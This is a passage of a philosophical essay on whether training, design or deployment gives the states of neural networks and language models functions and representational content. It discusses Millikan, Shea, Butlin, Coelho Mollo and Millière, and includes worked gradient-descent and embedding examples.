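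Piccinini makes a related distinction between derived and original content. The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish, so its content derives from the people who use it. The data in a conventional computer also get their content from programmers and users. But the content of thoughts cannot always derive from other thoughts, so some states must have original content. He argues that brains acquire it through evolution and learning, as they control a body and evaluate the results. In 2022 he described typical artificial networks as not acting through a body in real time and lacking an internal system of evaluative signals. He did not rule out machines with original content, and he meant his account to suggest what they would need.

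Self-maintenance accounts imply that a system has purposes of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. Bickhard mentions a guided missile that steers toward a source of infrared light, which serves the further goal of destroying an aircraft. The missile achieves this goal by destroying itself and is no worse off if it misses, so the goal seems to belong to whoever fired it. Swampman meets the condition because his survival depends on what he does from the moment he starts breathing.

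Bickhard also thinks that a system must be able to detect its own mistakes, and Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use this requirement to argue that a simple network cannot misrepresent. Suppose a network has learned to estimate people's ages from their wrinkles and classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. In their view, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles it responds to are there. But a system could detect its mistakes without being harmed by them. For example, a weather program could correct itself by comparing its forecasts with the actual weather, even if a wrong forecast did it no harm.

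Others think a system can have purposes even if nothing is at stake for it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that the purposes of machines derive from the people who build and use them, and that human purposes derive from natural selection. Bickhard objects that these relations are very different, because people can interpret a chess computer as pursuing a goal but natural selection does not interpret anyone. This is true, but selected-effect theories require only that an item's past effects explain why it is there, not that selection interpret anything.

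We can adapt Shea's rolling machine to test this. In his version, the machine learned to go to the 10-metre mark because it found power there. We could instead give it a battery that never runs down and let it learn from a counter that goes up by one whenever it reaches the mark. Its history would still explain why it goes to 10 metres. If a faulty register made it stop at 8, that history would still give us a reason to call the stop a mistake, even though the mistake would do the machine no harm.

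So a system may not need anything at stake to be wrong. But if a system's own purposes must be ones whose failure is bad for it, the adapted machine has none. A trained neural network seems to be in a similar position, because its weights can stay on a disk for years without doing anything to preserve themselves. If its activations have functions, those functions must come from how training produced the activations or from what people use the network to do.

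## Whether training gives parts of a network functions, 2018 to 2026

Training explains what the parts of a network do, much as natural selection explains why hearts pump blood. If selection gives hearts a function, perhaps training gives functions to parts of networks. In 2018 Shea counted learning from feedback among the processes that create functions, and several philosophers have since applied similar theories to artificial networks. Others think that a network's parts get their functions from the people who use it. The two approaches sometimes imply different answers about whether an activation is wrong.

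### One weight, step by step

We can follow gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights to lower the loss, in an imaginary network with a single weight, w. The network takes in a number x and predicts wx. If the correct answer is y, we can use the squared error as the loss:

L = (wx − y)².

The slope of the loss, which is the rate at which L changes with w, is then

∂L/∂w = 2x(wx − y).

Suppose x and y are both 1, w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

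| Step | w | Loss | Slope | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | −1.6 | 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.41 | −1.28 | 0.36 + 0.128 = 0.488 |

The error shrinks by a fifth at each step, so after 20 steps w is about 0.99.

This is only an illustration, but it differs from natural selection in ways that matter to theories of function. Each new value of w replaced the last, without any value copying itself or driving out a rival that existed beside it. The weight moved to 0.2 because a calculation at 0 favoured a slightly larger number, before the network had made any predictions with 0.2. A useful mutation, by contrast, spreads because it has already helped some animals.

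On Neander's definition, gradient descent creates no functions, because w has no ancestors whose success could explain it. Millikan's theory doesn't directly give w a function either, because w's value of 0.2 is not a copy of its earlier value, 0. Garson doesn't require copying, but he does require an item to outlast its rivals in a population, and the values 0, 0.2 and 0.36 never existed together. However, he offers this as a theory of biological functions and doesn't consider it a fault if the theory leaves out artifacts.

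Networks with more weights come closer to what Garson has in mind. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct answer is again 1, and both weights start at 0. The slopes are −2 and −4, so a single step takes the weights to 0.2 and 0.4. The prediction is then 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and learning stops because no error is left. Without w₂, w₁ would have kept growing towards 1. But w₂ has not displaced w₁, which still supplies a fifth of the prediction, even if one could call the error a resource that both weights use up.

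Engineers sometimes add to the loss a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. With a small penalty, w₁ would end up at 0 and w₂ just below 0.5, because w₂ can do the whole job with less total weight. This looks much more like one synapse displacing another. So training may involve competition of Garson's kind in some networks and not in others, depending on a technical choice that seems too minor to decide whether their parts have functions.

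Copying can also happen after training. A company might train ten versions of a network, keep the one that scores best and copy its weights to thousands of machines. This process involves both copying and competition, but it selects among whole networks. If all ten versions contained a certain part, the company could not have favoured that part for what it does when choosing among them.

### The case for functions from training

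Shea's theory fits gradient descent better, because it does not require copies or rivals. He also allows a system to learn from outcomes that are only close to the target, or from the bad effects of missing it. A rat in a pool learns to reach a submerged platform because it has to keep swimming until it gets there. Similarly, the network with one weight never predicts exactly 1, but its errors bring its predictions closer and closer to 1.

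By the end of training, the weight also has a history of persisting. Once w is close to 1, the slope is close to zero, so further training barely changes w. If a fault lowered w to 0.9 during training, the next steps would push it back up. So w stays near 1 because of the predictions it produces, which is the kind of explanation Wright wanted from functions.

Shea's task functions belong to whole systems, but Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also gives functions to parts. On his account, when learning stabilises a feature of a system, the feature's function is to produce the effect that caused it to be stabilised. One of his examples is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activations might come to correlate with pictures of pandas. Training will tend to preserve combinations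 of weights that make this pattern lead to the answer "panda", because that answer is right when the picture shows a panda.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as artificial selection. They argue that a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever helped reduce the loss, much as a biological trait has the function of doing what helped its bearers. They see a crucial difference between the two processes, since mutations are random but gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They argue that this difference does not matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

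The reply seems right about randomness, since a breeder who could choose mutations in advance would still be breeding for something. But it does not address the lack of copies and rivals, and the suggestion that training retains successful configurations is not quite accurate, because nearly every weight in a large network changes at nearly every step. An ability can last, however. For example, a pattern that distinguishes French from other languages might persist for thousands of steps while the weights that produce it drift, because changes that damaged it would raise the loss and later steps would tend to repair it. If training gives functions to anything, it probably gives them to what groups of weights do.

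Butlin thinks that some training also gives a system goals. In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the network gets the correct answer after each attempt, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a reward, and its actions help determine what it faces next. A system called DQN learned to play Atari games at a human level in this way, with the score as its reward. For each action a in a situation s, it estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect. It then corrected its estimate by a step in the direction of

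R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate for the move was 4, the result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises. DQN can thus learn to make a move for the sake of what it makes possible later, which is why Butlin says it has goals. AlexNet's parts have functions, as a heart does, but AlexNet is not pursuing anything.

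Reinforcement learning also resembles trial and error, in which an animal tries several behaviours and repeats the one that brings a reward. Garson accepts that trial and error creates functions. But DQN still adjusts its weights by gradient descent, so it can repeat a move because that move succeeded in the past, even if no particular weight was kept for that reason.

### Information that training never used

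A network usually contains more information than it needs for its task. To see how training treats this information, we can add a layer to the imaginary network. The first layer computes an activation h = vx, and the second uses it to predict uh. The slope of the loss for v is

∂L/∂v = 2ux(uh − y).

If u is 0, this slope is 0 no matter how large the error is, so training does not change v until the second layer uses h.

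Suppose a network is learning to tell whether photographs of gardens contain cats. Its weights start out random, and by chance one activation is high for photographs taken in the morning. If cats are no more common in the morning, using this activation will not lower the loss, so training may leave it mostly unchanged. A researcher could later use the activation to tell when a photograph was taken, much as people use tree rings to tell a tree's age, but the network itself does not use this information. The activation therefore does not have the function of indicating the time on any theory that bases functions on training.

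Other by-products depend on training. Suppose training changes a weight because the change makes one activation respond to pointed ears, and later layers use that activation to recognise cats. The same weight also feeds a second activation, which starts responding to roof gables, but no later layer uses it. Without training, nothing in the network would respond to gables. But responding to gables never lowered the loss, so it is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. On Butlin's account, it has no function because it did not cause the weight to be stabilised. Shea also denies functions to side effects that regularly accompany a useful outcome.

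So we cannot always identify these functions by examining the finished network. An activation that has no effect now may have helped reduce the loss early in training, and one that affects the output for an unusual photograph may never have affected the loss. Researchers could save copies of the network during training and check whether removing the activation from each copy would have raised its loss. This would be laborious, but biologists have much less evidence about what a trait did for an animal's ancestors.

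*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objects that teleosemantics takes for granted a system already organised into producers and consumers. In the two-layer network, producer and consumer develop together during training. With x = y = 1 and both weights at 0.5, the network predicts 0.25, and one step raises each weight to 0.575. Each slope is proportional to the other weight, so the more the second layer uses h, the more training can improve how the first layer produces it. This describes how the organisation arises, but Wu could still ask why it amounts to representation.

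### Parts that nobody planned

Someone who doubts that training creates functions might think the engineers do. The designer of a thermostat puts in a metal strip because she believes it will bend as the room cools, but engineers plan much less of a neural network. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, characterises a network by its architecture, the objective it should maximise, and its learning rule. An engineer can choose all three without any idea what a particular activation will respond to.

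Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions. The argument, as summarised in the 2026 reply *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, is that engineers need beliefs about how a part works to give it a function by intending it to do something. They have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque network, because training rather than hand-coding shaped those parts. The parts might still get functions from training. The argument also doesn't apply to the purpose of the whole network, since engineers normally know what they are building it for.

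Millikan's theory suggests how engineers' intentions could give the parts functions without such beliefs. Butlin points out that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or design. Engineers designed gradient descent to lower a loss by changing weights. By the rule for derived functions, the changed weights inherit the function of helping to lower the loss. If they do so by detecting French, detecting French is part of what they are for, even if no engineer has thought about it. On this view, functions from training depend at least partly on what people designed the training process to do.

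### The minerals in Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a more direct connection that does not depend on training. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. For instance, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training had a different objective. A part of the system has the function of doing F if its doing F helps the system perform its deployment function.

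The paper compares this with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped by forming them. The paper concludes that forming such structures was a function of the minerals. Likewise, an activation can have the function of carrying a piece of information even if the engineers have never heard of it.

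The second half of the definition is close to Cummins's causal-role functions, except that the system is *supposed* to have the capacity being explained, because people use the system for it. A part that fails to make its characteristic contribution malfunctions, and if that contribution was to carry information, the part misrepresents. Theories based on training can also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, but the paper claims a further advantage for deployment functions, because researchers who study the inside of AI models usually want to know how the parts contribute to what people now use the model for and how they might fail at it, whatever role the parts played in training.

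The word "characteristic" matters because a part that has stopped working no longer contributes anything, so without some comparison it would lose its function as soon as it failed. For an activation that goes wrong on one input, the obvious comparison is with the inputs on which it helps. The right comparison is less clear for a part that has never worked, such as an inventor's failed first model.

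Shea's theory also allows for functions from design. For example, someone could design a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, a behaviour that feedback could hardly have stabilised. But functions from design cannot explain where content first comes from, and neither can deployment functions, because any content they give to a network's states derives from what people think and want.

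### When training and use come apart

We can test the proposal on the network that looks for cats. Suppose 5 of every 100 training photographs labelled "cat" actually show a small fox. The network learns to produce an activation R for both cats and small foxes, and R leads it to answer "cat". Someone then uses the network to count the cats in her garden. A fox walks past the camera, and R occurs.

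If R's function comes from training, it is hard to call this a mistake. Producing R for small foxes lowered the loss, because the answer "cat" matched the label. Fodor's objection about Joan's teacher applies again, since the people who labelled the photographs meant to mark only cats. The wrong labels cause this problem, and training can often provide a standard of error. If the labels had been correct, producing R for a fox would have raised the loss, and we could say that R was supposed to be absent.

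The deployment account gives the expected answer in either case. The network's owner uses it to find cats, and R usually contributes by indicating cats, so R misrepresents when a fox triggers it. The training history still explains why the network makes this mistake.

A slightly different network is harder for the deployment account. Suppose it has one activation for cats and another, F, that responds only to small foxes. The network has learned from the wrong labels that F should also lead to the answer "cat". In the garden, F only causes errors, so it contributes nothing to counting cats and, by the definition of deployment functions, has no function in this use. If its content depends on such a function, F does not represent foxes or anything else. But a researcher trying to fix the network would want to know that it contains a fox detector. A theory based on training can classify F as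 one, because F lowered the loss by detecting small foxes. The deployment account was supposed to suit researchers who study how models fail, but here it assigns no content to the part that causes the failure.

Its defender could say that F merely correlates with foxes, and that this is all the researcher needs to know. Or she could appeal to other people who use the network for tasks that F helps with, but then F's content would depend on who those people are.

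Whether R is correct can also depend on who is using the network. Suppose one person uses the first network to unlock a cat flap, and her neighbour uses it, with the same camera, to sound an alarm when a small predator approaches his hens. When a small fox walks past, the network produces R, which unlocks the flap and sets off the alarm. R is wrong for the cat's owner, who needs it to indicate a cat, but right for the neighbour, who needs it to indicate a cat or a small fox.

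This is consistent, because functions can be relative to users. The same object can work well as a paperweight and badly as a doorstop. We could avoid the relativity by defining function by the designer's purpose, but then the account would lose much of its connection with current use, which was one of the main reasons for preferring it. We could also accept that "what does R represent?" has no answer until someone specifies a use. That is probably acceptable to engineers, but it is less satisfactory if we want to know what the network itself represents, because a new user could change the answer without changing anything in the network.

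If training history rather than deployment determines function, two systems that behave the same way can have different functions. Butlin imagines using supervised learning to train a network to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. On his view, only the reinforcement learner has goals, because only its training was sensitive to the later effects of its actions. The deployment account would give both systems the same function, since people could use either for the same job. Butlin also holds that a system that has learned goals by reinforcement keeps them after engineers freeze its weights, because its history still explains why it acts as it does. By the same reasoning, an activation would keep a function it got from training even if people used the network for something else for years.

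### What lasts for a moment, a conversation or years

A network carries information in its activations, which last for a single computation, and in its weights, which last until someone retrains it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the activations refer to things and can be true or false, while the weights encode what the model has learned. On this view, a model can have learned a fact that none of its current activations represent.

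Some results of a language model's computation last for a whole conversation. When the model processes a word, a mechanism called attention lets it use information from earlier words. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every word, known as its key and its value. The key helps determine how much weight the word gets when the model processes later words, and the value is the information the model uses from it. Programs usually keep these lists in a cache so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new word.

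Keeping a value in the cache does not alone give it a function, since an ordinary program keeps every value whether or not later words use it. But suppose a program has limited memory and discards the values that later words have used least. What the remaining values did would then explain why they outlasted others competing for the same memory. This would meet Garson's conditions better than gradient descent does, although he meant them for living things.

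Cached information can also go out of date. Suppose a user says at the start of a conversation that she lives in Paris, and later says that she has moved to Lyon. In most language models, computations for earlier words cannot draw on later ones, so the cached values for "Paris" stay the same. These values are now false if they represent where she lives now, but still true if they represent what she said at the start. Which of these they represent depends on how the system uses them, as with the target register in Shea's machine. A model that takes account of both statements may use the old values correctly, as a record of where she used to live.

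A model can rebuild a deleted cache from the text of the conversation, but if someone deletes the only copy of the weights, no conversation can restore what the model learned. Training also shaped the weights directly, whereas the activations and cached values from a new conversation did not exist during training, so any functions they have from training must come through the weights.

### Activations on a new prompt

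Suppose someone gives a language model a French sentence about persimmons on Mount Everest that nobody has written before. The resulting activations may never have occurred in exactly this form, so they have no past successes of their own. Millikan's chameleon had the same problem with its new skin pattern, and her solution can be applied to the model in four steps:

1. Training stabilises a group of weights because they produce activations that match the language of the text, which helps later layers to continue it.
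2. These weights then have a relational function, which is to produce activations that match the language of whatever text the model receives.
3. Given the new sentence, they produce a pattern that matches French.
4. The pattern inherits the function of getting later layers to continue in French.

The pattern can also be wrong. If an English sentence full of French place names makes the weights produce the French pattern, the pattern has the same derived function but does not match the text. If a researcher instead overwrites the activations with this pattern, it has no derived function from the weights, because they did not produce it. It may then be better to say that the researcher interfered with a representation than that the model misrepresented its text.

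This solution works only if training gave the weights a function, either directly or through the purpose of gradient descent. It also requires a definite relational function, and training may not provide one. The imaginary network with one weight learned from a single example, whose input and correct answer were both 1. We could describe the network's function as returning the number it receives, or as always returning 1. If it receives a 3, it will output a number close to 3, which is nearly right on the first description and badly wrong on the second.

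If the network also trained on 2 and 5, each with itself as the correct answer, this would rule out always returning 1, but not returning the input up to 5 and 5 for anything larger. We might prefer the simpler rule of always returning the input because it better explains how the weight lowered the loss, much as Millikan relies on the least detailed explanation of past success. This preference probably gives a clear answer for a French sentence that resembles millions of others. The model will still produce activations for a prompt unlike anything in training, but there may be no fact about what training gave them the function to do.

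## Words or the world: what a language model's states could be for, 2023 to 2026

A pattern of activations that tracks whether a text is in French seems to be about words, because the language of a text is a fact about its words. It is harder to say what a pattern is about if it appears whenever a text mentions Paris. It might represent the city, but a model trained only on text has encountered only words, so it might instead represent just the word "Paris" and the words that tend to occur near it. If training, or something else, gives a model's states functions, we still have to ask whether any of those functions are world-involving, meaning directed at things outside language.

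In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so it seems we would never learn what any of them stands for. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020, with a story that Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, then breaks the cable and answers in one islander's place. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word with a coconut. Researchers disagree about such arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about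 half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Information and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, gave Harnad's puzzle a new name because language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. They revised their argument before publishing it in 2026. The argument first distinguishes several things researchers call "grounding", such as connecting a word with other words, with a picture or with facts in a database. These connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how any representation connects with the world. The relevant kind is referential grounding, which is whatever makes a state about something in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees on this point but thinks the problem remains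 unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from theories like those of Millikan, Neander and Shea. A model's state refers to something in the world if:

1. it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes; and
2. a history of selection or learning has given it the function of carrying this information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about Paris because they have been there or learned about it from others, so facts about the city affect the text and, through it, the model. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is just as indirect, yet they can think about it. Williams is less sure, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" in a prompt hardly makes it more likely that there is a coconut nearby. But a model could still carry information about lasting facts.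 If Paris had not been the capital of France, much of what people wrote about France would be different, and so would the states of a model trained on it.

The second condition is harder. A language model's states help it predict the next token, and whether a prediction is right depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the states' proximate function. They argue that a state may also have an ultimate function, which it performs through prediction, much as the heart delivers oxygen by pumping blood. An ultimate function could involve the world, such as helping the model describe it accurately.

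### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining. They then usually fine-tune it, training it further for more specific purposes. In one method, people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

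Suppose the judges always prefer the more truthful answer. They choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because Canberra is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training then favours states for carrying information about which city is the capital. Success now depends on Australia itself and not just on what people write about it. The model can still give false answers, but when it does, its states fail to do what they are for.

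However, the algorithm receives only the judges' choices, so mistaken judges raise the same problem as the foxes labelled as cats. Perhaps the states' function is to carry information about what the judges believe. One could reply that people are mostly right about capitals, and that a judge who consults an atlas chooses based on the facts. This reply is good when judges check carefully, but otherwise a state that tracks what sounds convincing would work just as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

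Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Pretrained models could already produce impressive text, so it would be odd if a little further training were what made their states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive has little to do with having content. This seems right, since an edge-detecting neuron and Shea's rolling machine both have content without being impressive.

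Suppose a model acquires a state for Canberra during pretraining, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. But gradient descent also leaves useless states alone if they do not affect the loss, so the Canberra state could have persisted without being useful. Researchers could test whether its usefulness explains its persistence by damaging it partway through fine-tuning and seeing whether further training restores it.

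Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a surprising consequence of their emphasis on history. If one model is pretrained and fine-tuned, and another is only pretrained but by coincidence ends up with the same weights, the two will always give the same answers. Yet on their view, any state that got its content from fine-tuning in the first model lacks that content in the second. Someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts will find this hard to believe. A theory based on deployment avoids this result if people use the two models for the same things.

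### Prediction and the facts behind the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can create world-involving functions. Butlin doubted this in 2021 because the task of predicting words concerns only relations between words, though Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified this view.

The argument is that training should favour states that track what sentences describe, because there are far more ways of expressing facts than there are facts. Suppose a text states 100 facts about capitals, each in the same 50 wordings. A model could memorise all 5,000 sentences, but it would be more efficient to learn the 100 facts and the 50 wordings separately, which makes only 150 things to learn. Something like this seems to happen in a model that was trained only on records of a board game and whose states track the positions of the pieces. But the rules of a game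 constrain its records much more tightly than the facts constrain ordinary writing, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains.

Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model could learn to predict this language well, but its states would not have content about the world, so good prediction is not enough for such content. The example does not refute the argument from efficiency, because the language describes no facts for an efficient model to learn.

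The argument has a different weakness, because the 100 things that an efficient model learns could be facts about countries and their capitals or facts about which names go together. Either would let the model complete all 5,000 sentences. Efficiency is a reason to think that a state tracks something common to many sentences, but it doesn't settle whether that is a relation between places or between their names.

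A model can also pick up a new task from a prompt. For example, someone might list a few colour words with their amounts of red, green and blue, such as cyan with 0, 100 and 100, and then ask about another colour. The model's weights stay the same, but in some models the computation of an answer resembles gradient descent on the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this process selects activations for how well they meet the standard set by the examples, which here depends on the colours.

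"Selects" may be too strong, because nothing checks the model's new answer and success is not what makes the activations last. They may be more like the chameleon's new skin pattern. If pretraining favoured a mechanism for working out what task a prompt contains, the activations could derive their function from that mechanism. But this function would concern colours only if the mechanism was for getting things right about the world, and not just for continuing texts of that kind.

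### What an embedding describes

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to a much simpler system. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. In a talk at Umeå University, Mallory began with Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single embedding and uses neither attention nor fine-tuning. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (2017) describes one version, skip-gram, in which the network learns to predict the five words before and after each word in a text, and the weights leading from a word's input unit become its embedding.

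The network also has a list of numbers, c, for each word that might occur nearby. If w is the embedding of the given word, the probability of finding word i near it is

p(i | w) = exp(cᵢ · w) / Σₖ exp(cₖ · w),

where cᵢ · w is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. The sum in the denominator covers every possible nearby word. Suppose there are only three of these, and the embedding of "cat" is (2, 0).

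| Nearby word | c | c · w | exp(c · w) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purred | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.867 |
| barked | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.117 |
| voted | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.016 |

We can treat the first layer, which supplies the embedding, as its producer, and the second layer, which computes the probabilities, as its consumer. The consumer's job is to give high probabilities to words that occur near "cat". The embedding's content is what had to be true for the consumer to do this job, namely that "purred" occurred near "cat" much more often than the other two words did. Whether cats purr makes no difference. If every author had written that cats bark, the consumer would have needed an embedding that made "barked" the most likely word, even if real cats still purred. This supports Mallory's conclusion that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear.

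On this account an embedding can be wrong. If it made "voted" the most likely word near "cat", it would misrepresent how people use the word. Mallory classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, so they also have a directive content, presumably to predict the words in question. (Artiga's objection to this category would apply here too.)

Mallory also argues that changes to an embedding correspond to changes in its content, as turning a bee's dance turns the direction it represents. The formula shows how this works. Adding a list of numbers d to any embedding multiplies the odds of "purred" against "barked" by

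exp((c_purred − c_barked) · d).

If d is (−1, 1), this factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14. Adding d to the embedding of "cat" gives (1, 1), and the odds fall from 7.39 to 1, so the new embedding describes a word that occurs near "purred" and "barked" equally often.

The states of a large language model may not have the same kind of content as those of Word2Vec. In Word2Vec, the consumer's only job is to predict nearby words. A large model has many layers, and the consumer of an early state may have a more specific job, such as working out which country a sentence is about. If content depends on the consumer's own job, as Papineau holds, a state in the middle of a large model could be about a country even though the model as a whole learned only to predict words. But we would need a reason to describe that job as identifying a country rather than a group of words that people use in similar ways.

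### Whether the model uses the match

Williams considers whether, according to a structural theory, a language model's states can have content about the world. There is some evidence that models' activations share structure with the world. In one experiment, the similarities between models' activations for colour words modestly resembled the similarities between the colours. In another, researchers could estimate a place's location from the activations its name produced.

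As with maps and keys, sharing a structure with something is not enough to represent it. Language models raise another problem, because text has structure too. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in partly similar ways because the colours are partly similar. A model's activations might match the colours only because they match the way people use colour words.

Williams therefore follows Shea in requiring that the model exploit the match with the world. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the model's states, and the model's success must depend on how well these relations match relations in the world.

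There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the models seemed to add a vector to their activations that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector while a model was processing other countries, it often moved the output towards the capital, for example from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". But in many cases it raised the capital's rank without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

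We need to know what counts as success before we can decide whether it depends on a match with the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has given a false answer, but it has correctly predicted what most people would write. Williams uses a model's training history to decide which standard applies, so "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has only been pretrained but a failure for one fine-tuned to give true answers.

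Even a model whose only task is to predict words might use information about the world to do so. It could work out a country's capital, then adjust its answer if the writer seems bad at geography. Williams proposes a way to test this. People probably mention Sydney with Australia more often than Canberra, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja. Researchers could adjust a layer so that its structure fits either the real capitals or the cities that people mention most. If fitting the real capitals helps the model more, this suggests that the model exploits a match between the layer's structure and the world. For a pretrained model, "helps" has to mean predicting words better, but for a model fine-tuned for truth it means giving more true answers.

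A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They changed two models' activations for city names to fit the cities' real locations less well, and the models became worse at naming each city's country. But Williams points out that the researchers measured whether the answers were true, although both models had only been pretrained. The researchers also did not compare this change with one that made the activations fit patterns in the text less well.

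### Borrowed reference

Grindrod prefers to ask whether a language model's words have meaning, and leaves aside the content of its inner states. The British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished people who know a named thing directly, and can add to what a community knows about it, from "consumers", who only draw on that information. Millikan uses "consumer" in a different sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" in Evans's sense, but we can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models can use names in the same way.

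Millikan's view that words get their functions from their past effects leads to a similar conclusion. A language model produces a word because of how people have used that word before, so Grindrod thinks the model's words belong to the same history as ours. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, by contrast, the history of the words plays no part in explaining the marks.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite view, that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions. It argues that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that they cannot make up for this by deferring to other speakers. Grindrod accepts that people may need intentions to give a word its meaning, but doubts that everyone who later uses the word needs them.

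Even if Grindrod is right about words, this does not settle what a model's activations represent. An office printer also produces words people can understand, but we have no reason to think any of its states is about Paris.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to connect the history of words with what happens inside a model. On this account, reference depends on a "referential profile" rather than a single link between a word and a thing. The profile includes ways of describing the thing, telling it apart from others and correcting mistakes about it. A model uses one part of the profile for "Paris" in a question about capitals and another in a question about the Louvre, and it has to use a different profile for Paris, Texas. A model's profile is derivative because it comes entirely from what people have written, while a person's may also include memories of the city.

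This suggests that reference could be a matter of degree, since a system might have more or less of a profile. But a richer profile would not necessarily be about the world. A model could distinguish the two cities called Paris by learning that people write about them in different contexts. Rhee would answer that the contexts differ because of people's dealings with the cities themselves. This is a reason to think the model carries information about the cities, but on a teleological theory it must also have the function of carrying that information to represent them.

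### Text and light

A frog gets information about insects through light, and a language model gets information about cities through text. If the frog's state can represent the insect rather than the light, one might expect the model's state to represent the city rather than the text.

The analogy between a frog and a language model is weakest for models that have only been pretrained. An insect causes a pattern of light, the frog responds to the light, and it succeeds if it catches the insect. The insect is both what caused the light and what the frog needs. Similarly, a city causes people to write about it, and the model responds to what they wrote. But the model succeeds if it predicts more of their writing, whether or not the writing is true.

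This matters for theories that rely on explanations of past success. The least detailed explanation of why magnetosomes helped bacteria mentions oxygen but not magnetism. For a pretrained model, the least detailed explanation is that some words help predict others. We need to mention the city only if we ask why these words go together. So the principle that favoured distant content (oxygen) for the bacteria seems to favour nearby content (words) for the model. Fine-tuning can change this, because a model trained to give true answers succeeds only if its words fit the world, at least where the judges know the facts.

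Text also differs from the light an insect reflects to a frog because text already has content. People write partly to inform readers, so a language model seems more like someone reading about a distant city than like a frog. But readers often act on what they read. Someone who follows wrong directions to a museum will not find it, whereas a pretrained model that reproduces the same directions may have predicted the text perfectly.

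Giving a model pictures or a body does not automatically solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps for a robot. CLIP succeeds if it finds the right caption, and SayCan's language model is not trained further on whether the robot's actions succeed. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in newer models that learn from images, the state of a robot's body and its movements together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which makes the comparison with the frog much closer. If training penalises such a robot for failing to pick up a cup, a state that misrepresents where the cup is will lead to a penalty, whatever people have written about cups.

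## What experiments on network activations show, 2022 to 2026

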